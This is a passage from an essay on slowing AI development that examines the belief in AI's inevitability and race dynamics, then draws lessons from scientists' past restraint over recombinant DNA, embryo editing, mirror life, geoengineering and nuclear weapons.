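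The taboo cannot have been very strict by 2022. On LessWrong's index page *Slowing Down AI*, a post that lc published that April has 679 points from readers' votes, and Grace's December essay has 551. Some of those votes may have come later, but they suggest that many readers were glad somebody had raised the subject.

One item on Grace's list is more a mistake in reasoning than a motive. She suspected that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force as either unlimited or nothing. They dismiss a delay because it can't last forever, or a regulation because it would miss one dangerous project. By the same reasoning, she argued, Yudkowsky would have given up on technical safety in 2005, when he noticed the obstacles. She admitted that this diagnosis might be very unfair. If it is right, the belief that AI will eventually arrive did shape strategy, by leading people to conclude that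 slowing it down is worthless, which doesn't follow.

### Who benefits from the belief

Critics called the belief in inevitability convenient before any of these communities existed. Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that the myth of technological inevitability is "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience", because people who accept it no longer feel responsible for what they build. He was accusing his colleagues of evading responsibility, which they could do even if they made no money from the technology.

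Recent critics have directed the charge at companies. *How to be ‘anti-AI’ in the 21st century* (2025), a debate piece in a political economy journal, calls AI "seemingly inevitable, yet open to contestation" and calls for overcoming the feeling that there is no alternative. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) urges journalists and academics to stop repeating corporate narratives about inevitability. It argues that stories about a race between companies or countries hide that nobody asked ordinary people whether they wanted to take part. It focuses instead on who decides how employers and schools use AI, and who gets the gains. Those decisions remain open even if AI is certain to arrive.

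Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres offer a different history in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They trace the drive to build AGI to a family of ideologies that includes Extropianism and Singularitarianism, and those ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics. They say AGI's builders use the language of safety to evade accountability, and they want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can test those properly. Their account supports the explanation that people wanted AGI first and found reasons afterwards. The link to eugenics explains present behaviour less persuasively, because people can take up an ambition without sharing the views of everyone who once held it.

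Karpf makes a narrower charge against Amodei. He thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but he also thinks good intentions warp in predictable ways when a company claims a potential market of $30 trillion. He argues that every part of Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic. For instance, outside evaluators would do similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, and if they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

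However, critics can use self-interest to explain opposite positions. If a laboratory says nobody can slow AI, they can point out that this excuses it for racing. When Amodei called for a slowdown, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Berkowitz quotes, accused him of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. If both positions serve the company, its interests don't explain why it changed from one to the other. It is more useful to predict that a leading company will prefer forms of restraint that preserve its lead. Amodei's plan fits this, since he promised that companies could slow down together without sacrificing commercial advantage.

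A self-serving belief can also be true. A drug company profits from claiming that its drug works, but the drug may still work. Some people who doubt that restraint is feasible, including Yudkowsky in 2023, would much prefer to be wrong. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, argues that restraint matters because safety research takes time, but doubts that countries can achieve it together. Critics of the laboratories can therefore ask for better evidence than a chief executive's word, but they still have to answer the argument that restraint is infeasible.

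### How the belief can make itself true

Suppose each developer speeds up because it believes the others will. Each then sees the others speeding up and concludes that its belief was right. By then the belief is accurate, but it also helped cause the race.

In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of talking about an AI race from the dangers of having one. They accepted that the talk partly reflected real changes, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they warned that both the talk and a race itself could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict between states more likely. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports a similar warning from a collection of Cambridge essays, whose contributors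 thought the accuracy of the race idea mattered less than its potential to be self-fulfilling.

Grace's game of two sides that each choose whether to build AI can show when this happens. Let *p* be the chance that building destroys everything, and *q* the chance that a government gives to its rival building. Keep her payoffs, but count destruction as a loss of 100 units instead of ten. Building then beats abstaining by

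9 − 110*p* + 100*pq*

so the government should build if

*q* > (110*p* − 9) / (100*p*)

| Chance that building destroys everything | The government builds if it thinks the chance of its rival building is above |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0% (it always builds) |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 50% | 92% |

Two governments might both put the risk at 10%. If each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will build, both will build and feel vindicated. If each thinks that chance is 10%, both will abstain and feel just as vindicated, even though the technology and the governments' aims are the same.

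At a risk of 5%, a government builds AI regardless of what it expects its rival to do. If its leaders say they are building because the rival will, they are only justifying a choice they would have made anyway. At a risk of 20%, believing there is a 30% chance that the rival will build is no longer enough to start a race.

The payoffs are invented, and real governments can watch each other and change course. Fear of a rival can also be a response to the rival's actual decision to build, in which case the fear is accurate and did not create the race. But Grace thinks the idea of a race sticks in people's minds even when the incentives don't support it. She observes that people expect an enemy to believe falsehoods that help it to race, and that this expectation feels realistic to them.

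Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for an American race to superintelligence is self-defeating. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But on those assumptions, a race also makes war between great powers more likely, because a state about to lose everything has a reason to attack first. They also expect a race to increase the risk of losing control of the AI and to undermine liberal democracy. Someone who accepts the assumptions should therefore use a higher figure for the danger in Grace's game, and so would need to be surer of what the rival will do before building.

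The belief can also become self-fulfilling through public opinion. Grace cites a representative British survey in which people felt they had no control over how AI developed. They blamed the power of companies and governments, or thought that technology takes its course. People who feel this way are less likely to demand rules, which leaves politicians with little reason to write them.

Developers can also come to expect restraint from one another, and they seemed to on 12 September 2026, when the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Each learned that the others at least said they wanted to slow down. But a developer that trusts such statements may fall behind if the others don't slow down. Embedded evaluators could reassure it, but not if Karpf is right that they would come to depend on the companies they watch.

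## Research that scientists held back: recombinant DNA, edited embryos, mirror life and geoengineering

Scientists' attempts to hold back research in their own fields can help test coordination pessimism. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases that seemed somewhat similar to AI development. It concluded that such attempts are more likely when the risks are obvious, the field is small, respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals support them, and the government looks ready to step in if scientists don't act. Most of these conditions applied to biologists in the 1970s.

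### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to make recombinant DNA by joining bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The combined DNA might have been able to multiply in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. That June a microbiologist named Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg asked other colleagues, could not be sure his staff were safe, and put off the next step.

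The field moved ahead despite Berg's restraint. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where the genes worked and multiplied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Unilateral futility predicts this outcome, although Cohen and Boyer did a different experiment from the one Berg had given up.

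Their method made such experiments much easier, and scientists who heard about it at a conference that summer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The academy turned to Berg, who in July 1974 published a letter with ten others, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Cohen and Boyer, who were ahead in the field, both signed.

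The signatories had no power over anyone else, and many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says that everyone observed the moratorium. It lasted seven months. In February 1975, 155 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should follow. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 83 participants from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. In a show of hands, an overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research could proceed if scientists contained it properly.

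### Graded containment

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the American work, turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines prohibited a few experiments and set a required level of physical and biological containment for every other type. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. Biological containment meant using bacteria that would probably die outside the laboratory. At the middle of its three levels, only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive an escape.

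NIH could enforce these rules only at institutions it funded, by withholding money. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, reports that members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, none of which reached the floor of either house. Several towns and two states made the guidelines compulsory. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to stop all work at the two highest levels for six months while a board of residents studied the question. The board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, it recommended letting the research continue with a few extra restrictions.

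Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, was less confident than the National Library of Medicine about how well voluntary restraint had worked. Scientists had kept to a voluntary halt for months, but he doubted that voluntary rules would last for years. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he wrote that by 1976 the agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists". He issued the guidelines before NIH had completed an environmental impact statement because he thought waiting would be worse than risking a lawsuit.

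NIH soon began to relax the guidelines. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes the main steps. Many of them concerned K-12, a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of the studies.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, no rules for the least hazardous, and a procedure for further changes |
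| January 1980 | Lower containment for some experiments with K-12, and less paperwork |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for experiments with other organisms |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | A simplified version, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding |

Experts at a workshop in 1977 agreed that the E. coli strain K-12 was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. By 1981 opinion had moved so far that David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and helped to organise Asilomar, proposed making the guidelines voluntary, though the NIH committee refused.

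### What the delay cost

Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed revision within six months of publication. NIH took two and a half years to revise them because it had included no procedure for changing them, and each change brought hearings, environmental assessments and criticism from people who wanted stricter rules. He regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote the first version had consulted so few experts on infectious disease. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations. Berg wrote to a senator in 1977 that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous".

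The rules also affected the race to make human insulin in bacteria. The Harvard Crimson (1978) described the competition between Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard and researchers in California. The Californians worked with Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976. They built the insulin gene chemically, which let them avoid the strict rules on copying natural human genes. Gilbert had to take his work on the human gene to a high-security laboratory in England, where the experiment failed. Another group, at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and repeated the work.

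Even so, the delay was short. Bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982, eight years after the moratorium began. Some patients may have waited longer than necessary, but the biotechnology industry still grew quickly despite the controversy.

The moratorium is good evidence that scientists in several countries can agree to stop promising work, even when some of them are competing, but weaker evidence that they could stop for good. According to the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), the techniques had no practical application yet, so nobody had to withdraw a product. The scientists also expected to resume soon.

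Katja Grace studied the case years before she argued for slowing AI. In *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), she concluded that the dangers had turned out to be "close to non-existent", so nobody can tell from the outcome whether the precautions would have worked. She was also unsure whether the scientists would have halted the field if the risk had looked worse. They had postponed a few especially dangerous experiments, but many wanted to continue their work and keep the government out of it, and many thought that nobody should constrain science at all.

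The guidelines still exist but now place few constraints on ordinary research. In 2018 NIH proposed removing its registration and reporting requirements for trials that put genes into patients, because other regulators already covered them.

### Edited embryos

The Asilomar organisers kept the genetic engineering of human beings off the agenda. It became a practical question after 2012, when biologists developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA. When doctors use it to edit a patient's blood cells, for instance, the changes end with that patient, but changes to an embryo that becomes a child can pass to the child's descendants, none of whom agreed to them.

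In December 2015 Baltimore chaired an international summit on gene editing in Washington. Its organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. They did not ask scientists to stop editing embryos in the laboratory.

Much of the enforcement came from law. Many European countries had banned heritable genetic changes long before CRISPR. Since 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and such trials are illegal without the agency's permission. By 2020, about 75 countries prohibited the practice, and none expressly allowed it.

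He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway, and in November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls from embryos in which he had edited a gene called CCR5, hoping to make the girls resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. The children's fathers had HIV, but clinics could already safely prevent fathers from passing on the virus, so the children had little to gain from the risk. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited the procedure but set no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China later made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo.

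He Jiankui's experiment shows that a small team can break a norm of this kind with an ordinary fertility clinic and a tool found in thousands of laboratories. Some foreign scientists knew about his plans beforehand and did not make them public. A coordination pessimist could reasonably point out that the experiment happened even though almost every expert opposed it.

But for at least seven years after He Jiankui's announcement, nobody else publicly reported the birth of an edited baby. In March 2019 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called for a worldwide moratorium on heritable editing. That summer the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to produce edited babies, but his government called this premature, and he announced no births. The breach strengthened the restriction, because China passed a harsher law and other scientists saw a colleague go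 to prison.

It is also a fairly weak test. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so only a few of them would need editing. More people would be attracted to editing as a way to improve the genes of healthy children, but many traits that parents might want depend on hundreds or thousands of genes, and nobody can yet edit that many safely. People have therefore given up little by accepting the restriction so far, and it will be harder to maintain if the technique improves.

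Several companies now want to improve embryo editing. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York startup founded by Cathy Tie. The company aims to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks, and is testing its technology on cells. Preventive, a California company whose backers include Sam Altman, raised about $30 million in 2025 to research the same question. Its founder said the company would not go ahead unless the procedure proved safe.

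These companies are trying to show that editing is safe, which is only half of what the 2015 summit asked for. If they succeed, people will still disagree about whether it is acceptable, but the most widely shared objection will be gone. The American restriction is also fragile, because it lapses if Congress leaves it out of any year's budget.

### Mirror life

Many molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms. The amino acids in our proteins are left-handed, for instance, and the sugars in our DNA are right-handed. Chemists can make the opposite forms, and biologists could in principle assemble a whole bacterium from them. Glickstein and colleagues (2026) write in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND, that nobody has created such an organism yet, but that scientists might be able to in ten to 30 years.

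In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect or destroy a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it. If it found enough food whose molecules have no handedness, it might spread unchecked through people, animals and plants.

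Some of the people who gave the warning had wanted to make mirror cells. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had a grant to work towards one, but gave up the project when she and her colleagues began to understand the danger. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who also signed the warning, said in 2025 that nearly everyone agreed that creating mirror life was "a very, very bad idea" (Ireland, 2026, *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*). The warning is unusually credible because it came from scientists in the field, some of whom gave up their own ambitions.

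The group asked funders not to fund work on mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe. Scientists who met at Asilomar in February 2025, for the fiftieth anniversary of Berg's conference, also called on researchers not to create mirror life. Participants at further meetings in Paris and Manchester that year discussed where to set limits, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that scientists internationally have taken up the question, and Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, writes that some of them are pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions on the research. For now, limits on the research depend mostly on the decisions of scientists and funders. Glickstein and colleagues wrote their guide for officials who might be new to the idea,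 so governments are still at an early stage.

This restraint has done very little harm, because it began before the technology existed. No patient depends on a mirror bacterium, and few scientists had built careers on trying to make one. The restraint will do more harm if the limits extend to mirror-image molecules. These molecules cannot reproduce as bacteria do, and they are promising as medicines because the body's enzymes break them down slowly.

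Ireland writes that preventing mirror life is harder than people might think, and that scientists have to decide which research to rule out. A mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine cells use to make proteins, could make mirror-image drugs much more cheaply, but it would remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell. If scientists rule out only the finished cell, a reckless laboratory may have just a few steps left to take, but ruling out the ribosome as well would mean giving up something useful. Bill Joy foresaw this difficulty with relinquishment in 2000.

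The number of laboratories that could do the work matters even more. Suppose, to take invented figures, that each capable laboratory has a 1% chance of ignoring the norm in a given decade, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* laboratories ignores it is

1 − 0.99^*n*

With five capable laboratories, the chance is about 5%. With 100 it is 63%, and with 500 it is more than 99%. The norm would be equally strong in each case, but progress in the rest of biology would have made the work easier. This illustrates Bostrom's point about falling effort. Stopping early is so valuable because people can still withhold the tools that would raise the number of capable laboratories from five to 500.

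A single breach would also matter far more than He's did. His experiment put three children at risk, and their doctors can monitor them, whereas an escaped mirror bacterium might be impossible to recall. So although the norm against edited embryos has held fairly well, an equally strong norm would not be enough for mirror life.

### Solar geoengineering

Control over the Earth's temperature is probably the largest prize that scientists have held back from. Aircraft or balloons could release tiny particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where they would reflect some sunlight back into space. The physics is simple. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 had the same effect, cooling the planet by about half a degree for a few years.

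AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that geoengineering would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. It puts the indirect costs, such as less solar power and perhaps poorer harvests, at around $100 billion a year or less. Even with the lowest benefit and the highest costs, the world would gain about $890 billion a year (1,000 − 10 − 100).

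AI Impacts also judges that the risks of geoengineering are much smaller than those of letting climate change continue. That is too confident for something nobody has tried. The particles might shift rainfall or damage the ozone layer, and if people suddenly stopped releasing them, the warming they had masked would return within years. Currie points out in *Geoengineering Tensions* that scientists understand the basic theory well but can't easily predict how such a large and complicated system would respond.

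For a long time most climate scientists avoided geoengineering because they feared that a cheap way to cool the planet would give governments an excuse not to cut emissions. Before 2006 only one or two papers a year appeared on it. That year Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, published an essay arguing that scientists should study it. By 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Crutzen's essay had largely ended the taboo on publishing, which suggests that many researchers were already privately interested and were waiting for somebody to go first.

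The resistance to outdoor experiments lasted much longer. A British project called SPICE planned to send up a tethered balloon with a hose one kilometre long and spray a small amount of water, which would not have affected the climate. In September 2011 the project's public funder postponed the test because it thought the team had not talked enough with the public about the possible effects. More than 50 campaigning organisations then signed a letter demanding an end to the project. The team cancelled the test in May 2012, saying that there were no proper rules for such research and that one investigator had a conflict of interest because of a patent application.

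Harvard researchers planned a similar experiment, SCoPEx, in which a balloon would release up to about two kilograms of chalk-like dust and measure how it behaved. In 2021 they wanted to test the balloon over Sweden without releasing anything. Environmental groups objected, as did the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region. The project's advisory committee then recommended a delay. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

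Campaigners got both teams to cancel balloon flights that could hardly have harmed anyone. Currie argues that such failures also discourage other scientists. Geoengineering research is already a risky choice for a young researcher because it is speculative and needs people from several disciplines. When a well-funded project collapses in public, researchers and funders put their effort elsewhere.

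Holding back experiments on geoengineering also helped to prevent its use. According to AI Impacts, large countries are unwilling to deploy it without outdoor tests of its effects and risks. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, notes that this is partly circular, because opponents say nobody has shown that geoengineering is safe, but their opposition to the research is the reason nobody has. A government that badly wanted the technology could get around this by paying for the tests itself.

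### How tempting geoengineering really was

Geoengineering looks at first like strong evidence against the view that people always take up a technology with a large enough payoff. The trouble is that the gains would go to the whole world, while somebody in particular would have to pay, and take the blame for the next drought. AI Impacts considers who might have acted:

| Possible actor | What it could gain | What stands in the way |
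|---|---|---|
| A large group of countries | Most of the $1–10 trillion a year | They would have to agree on a controversial plan, and the law is unclear |
| One large country | About $10 billion a year, after costs | Too little research to know the risks |
| A coastal city | Less flooding | Sea walls cost about the same or less |
| A large oil company | Protection for its market | A public backlash that could cost it customers |

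A large country would gain about $10 billion a year, roughly one thousandth of the highest estimate for the world, which might not be worth a quarrel with its neighbours over who controls the climate. Korzekwa says that this uncertainty about who could capture the value is the biggest reason to doubt that the case shows strong resistance to temptation. He is right, and the same uncertainty makes geoengineering a poor guide to technologies whose owners can keep most of the profit. Still, $10 billion a year is a lot of money, and no country has tried to collect it.

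It is also too early to say that people have given up geoengineering. The damage from warming is still growing, which makes geoengineering more tempting. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research on cooling the planet, including small outdoor experiments. Several American states have moved to restrict geoengineering. Tennessee banned it in 2024 and Florida did in 2025, partly because some voters believe that aircraft are already spraying them with chemicals.

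### When companies arrive

Scientists enforce taboos on one another mostly through their control of grants, jobs, publication and respect. A company with investors needs these much less. Currie limited his argument about geoengineering to universities because industry has different incentives.

In 2022 an American startup called Make Sunsets launched balloons containing sulphur dioxide from Mexico without asking the scientific community or the Mexican government. The company sells "cooling credits" to customers who want to offset their emissions. Academic teams had tried for years to get permission for more modest experiments and failed. The amounts of gas were far too small to affect the climate, and the first balloons carried no instruments to record what it did, so the launches did not produce the evidence that SPICE and SCoPEx were designed to collect. In response, Mexico announced that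 it would ban such experiments.

Stardust Solutions, a more serious company founded by Israeli physicists, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particles. It says it would deploy them only if governments hired it. Scientists' disapproval did not keep either company out of the field. But a company can't cool the planet by selling credits to a few enthusiasts, and Stardust can't succeed if governments refuse to hire it.

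The biotechnology companies of the 1970s, by contrast, were free to ignore the NIH guidelines, but most followed them. In 1980 NIH made this easier by letting companies register their experiments and promising to protect their trade secrets. Congress had recently considered regulating the companies, and one that caused an accident after ignoring the guidelines could have expected lawsuits and much harsher laws. NIH was also loosening the rules every few months, and the rules set out how to make insulin safely rather than forbidding it. Companies gave up little by complying, so their compliance is weak evidence that a company would respect a taboo on its main product.

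Embryo editing is a better test, because the taboo forbids exactly what the new companies hope to sell. These companies have already weakened it, and investors now openly fund work that few respectable scientists would have defended in the months after He's announcement. But other companies are defending the taboo. In May 2025 an industry group for gene and cell therapy joined two scientific societies in calling for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. The industry group's members treat patients who are already alive, and a scandal over edited babies could turn the public against their products too.

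The law hinders these startups more than their colleagues' opinion does. A company that wants to sell edited embryos needs clinics, doctors and paying parents, and in most rich countries all of them would be breaking the law or risking their licences. The company could move to a country with weaker rules, as Yudkowsky once planned to do with AI, but parents would have to travel there, and it would lose most of its market until richer countries changed their laws.

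No such laws cover mirror life, but no company is trying to create a mirror bacterium. Drug companies want mirror molecules, which they can make without the organism. If mirror ribosomes become valuable, some of those companies will have a reason to oppose limits on them. Governments would find it easier to set those limits before that happens.

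## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power

Biologists have mostly held back from editing embryos and making mirror bacteria, while nobody badly needs either. Restraint was harder for physicists, who learned in the winter of 1938–39, months before the Second World War, that uranium atoms could split. A few of them saw at once that Hitler might use the discovery to build a bomb.

### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

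The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about this since 1933, when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If an atom struck by one neutron released two, those two could strike two more atoms, and so on. He persuaded the British government to keep his patent on the idea secret. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that in 1935 Szilard suggested physicists in a few countries should share dangerous results only with one another. He expected most people to find this premature "until it will be too late to take any action".

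By March 1939 Szilard and Enrico Fermi, both refugees at Columbia University in New York, had separately found that splitting uranium releases neutrons. Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy had been "Nuts!", but he agreed to abide by a majority vote, and the group asked a journal to hold back its papers. Two leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington promised their support. Niels Bohr, then the most respected nuclear physicist, doubted the plan would work but went along with it.

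That left Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which refused in April. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. His team also doubted that others would keep quiet, and feared losing the credit and money they needed to develop nuclear power. As far as they could tell, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. They had also read a mistaken news report that Americans had already published the same result. They published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases. Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

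The agreement failed partly because of avoidable mistakes, including a misleading news report and an unconvincing telegram. Only two groups in the world were doing this experiment, and Weart thinks the French might have taken the proposal more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them. The case therefore only partly supports the coordination pessimist, who would expect one laboratory to refuse and spoil the agreement for the rest. Even if the agreement had succeeded, though, other laboratories could have repeated the measurement before long.

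The physicists were more successful at withholding results in 1940, after the war had begun. Fermi reluctantly kept quiet about his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that ordinary graphite could be used to slow neutrons in a reactor. A Princeton physicist withheld a paper predicting that reactors would produce what we now call plutonium. That summer, without government involvement, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them.

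Weart argued that the silence about carbon might have changed the war, because German scientists wrongly rejected graphite and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. However, *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) reports that the German measurement was correct, because German graphite was less pure than American graphite. This weakens Weart's argument but doesn't refute it, since Fermi's result would have shown the Germans that purer graphite was worth making.

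Despite efforts at secrecy, two Californian physicists published an important result in June 1940, the first step towards plutonium, and German scientists read it. An army report of February 1942 praised the new element as an explosive, but nobody had worked on it in the meantime. Since the Germans did not follow up this result, it is hard to believe that hiding others made much difference. In a study summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Katja Grace similarly concluded that Szilard's efforts had probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the project was far behind for other reasons.

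### The race against Germany

Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, Germany had the physicist Werner Heisenberg, and as soon as the war began its army took over a group of scientists studying uranium. But Popp and colleagues conclude that a German bomb programme "was never started". The uranium project cost about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, while the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, cost $2 billion. Germany produced less uranium metal in the whole war than the Americans put into one test reactor in Tennessee.

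Cost was one obstacle to a German bomb. Another was that no one in Germany worked out for the government how a uranium bomb could function, as Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, had done in a few days in March 1940. Officials therefore never had a basis for deciding whether to spend billions. After the quick victory over France, they also saw little need for such a weapon. The historian Mark Walker is more willing to say that German scientists tried to build a bomb, depending on what "tried" means, but he agrees that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort required.

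Some of the evidence was in libraries. Peierls read the German physics journals in the early years of the war and found them reassuring, because leading physicists were still publishing on unrelated subjects. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, noted a German paper that suggested its authors were far behind, but he warned that it might be a deception. The problem with this kind of caution is that almost any sign of a rival's weakness can count as a trick.

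Better evidence came from Alsos, a military intelligence team that followed the Allied armies into Europe. In November 1944, eight months before the first American atomic test, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his recollection of the find.

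### Rotblat leaves and the work goes on

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the bomb project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. He had begun to doubt that Germany could finish first, but stayed because he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut", as quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remark over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had given up on a bomb, he asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed.

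Rotblat asked other scientists why they stayed. He writes in *Rotblat Account* that the most common answer was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought the majority had no moral scruples and were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

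By mid-1944, about 125,000 people were working on the project, and the government had spent so much that stopping was hardly conceivable. The purpose gradually changed from deterring Germany to a first strike on Japan, so the Americans finished the bomb without the belief in a German race that had helped start the project. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, points out that this shift makes some scientists look as if they changed their minds, when in fact the goals changed.

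Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the schedule, as unilateral futility predicts for one scientist among thousands. But unilateral futility was false for the United States, because no other country was close to a bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, using a design its spies had copied from Los Alamos. If the Americans had stopped when Rotblat did, the world would probably have gone without nuclear weapons for at least another four years, and perhaps much longer.

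German intelligence apparently knew nothing of the scale of the American effort, so that effort did not provoke the German programme the Allies feared. But the finished bomb did provoke a race with the Soviet Union, because Stalin greatly expanded the small Soviet programme after Hiroshima. Bohr had warned Rotblat at Los Alamos that this might happen.

### Kennedy's forecast

By 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. At *The President's News Conference* of 21 March that year, John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, unless negotiators succeeded in banning nuclear tests. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25.

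Before this warning, Kennedy had already made a forecast that proved much too high. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes him as saying that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. People often credit diplomacy for the gap between the later warning and today's total of nine, but the warning may also have been too high to begin with.

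| Year | Kennedy's figure | Countries with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 10 to 20 | 5 |
| 1970 | 10 | 6, probably including Israel |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 6, or 7 counting India, which had tested a device |
| 2026 | None | 9 |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty can't explain much of the gap, because it took effect only in 1970, when the number of nuclear-armed states was already four below Kennedy's figure. The test ban he obtained in August 1963 can't explain much of it either, since it allowed underground tests. He probably overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb enough to pay for it.

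### How governments limited the spread

A bomb needs either plutonium or uranium with a high concentration of the isotope uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Both are hard to produce. By the end of the war the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee used almost 1% of America's electricity. Plutonium forms inside a reactor at about three-quarters of a gram a day for each megawatt of power. A 100-megawatt reactor therefore makes

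0.75 × 100 = 75 grams a day

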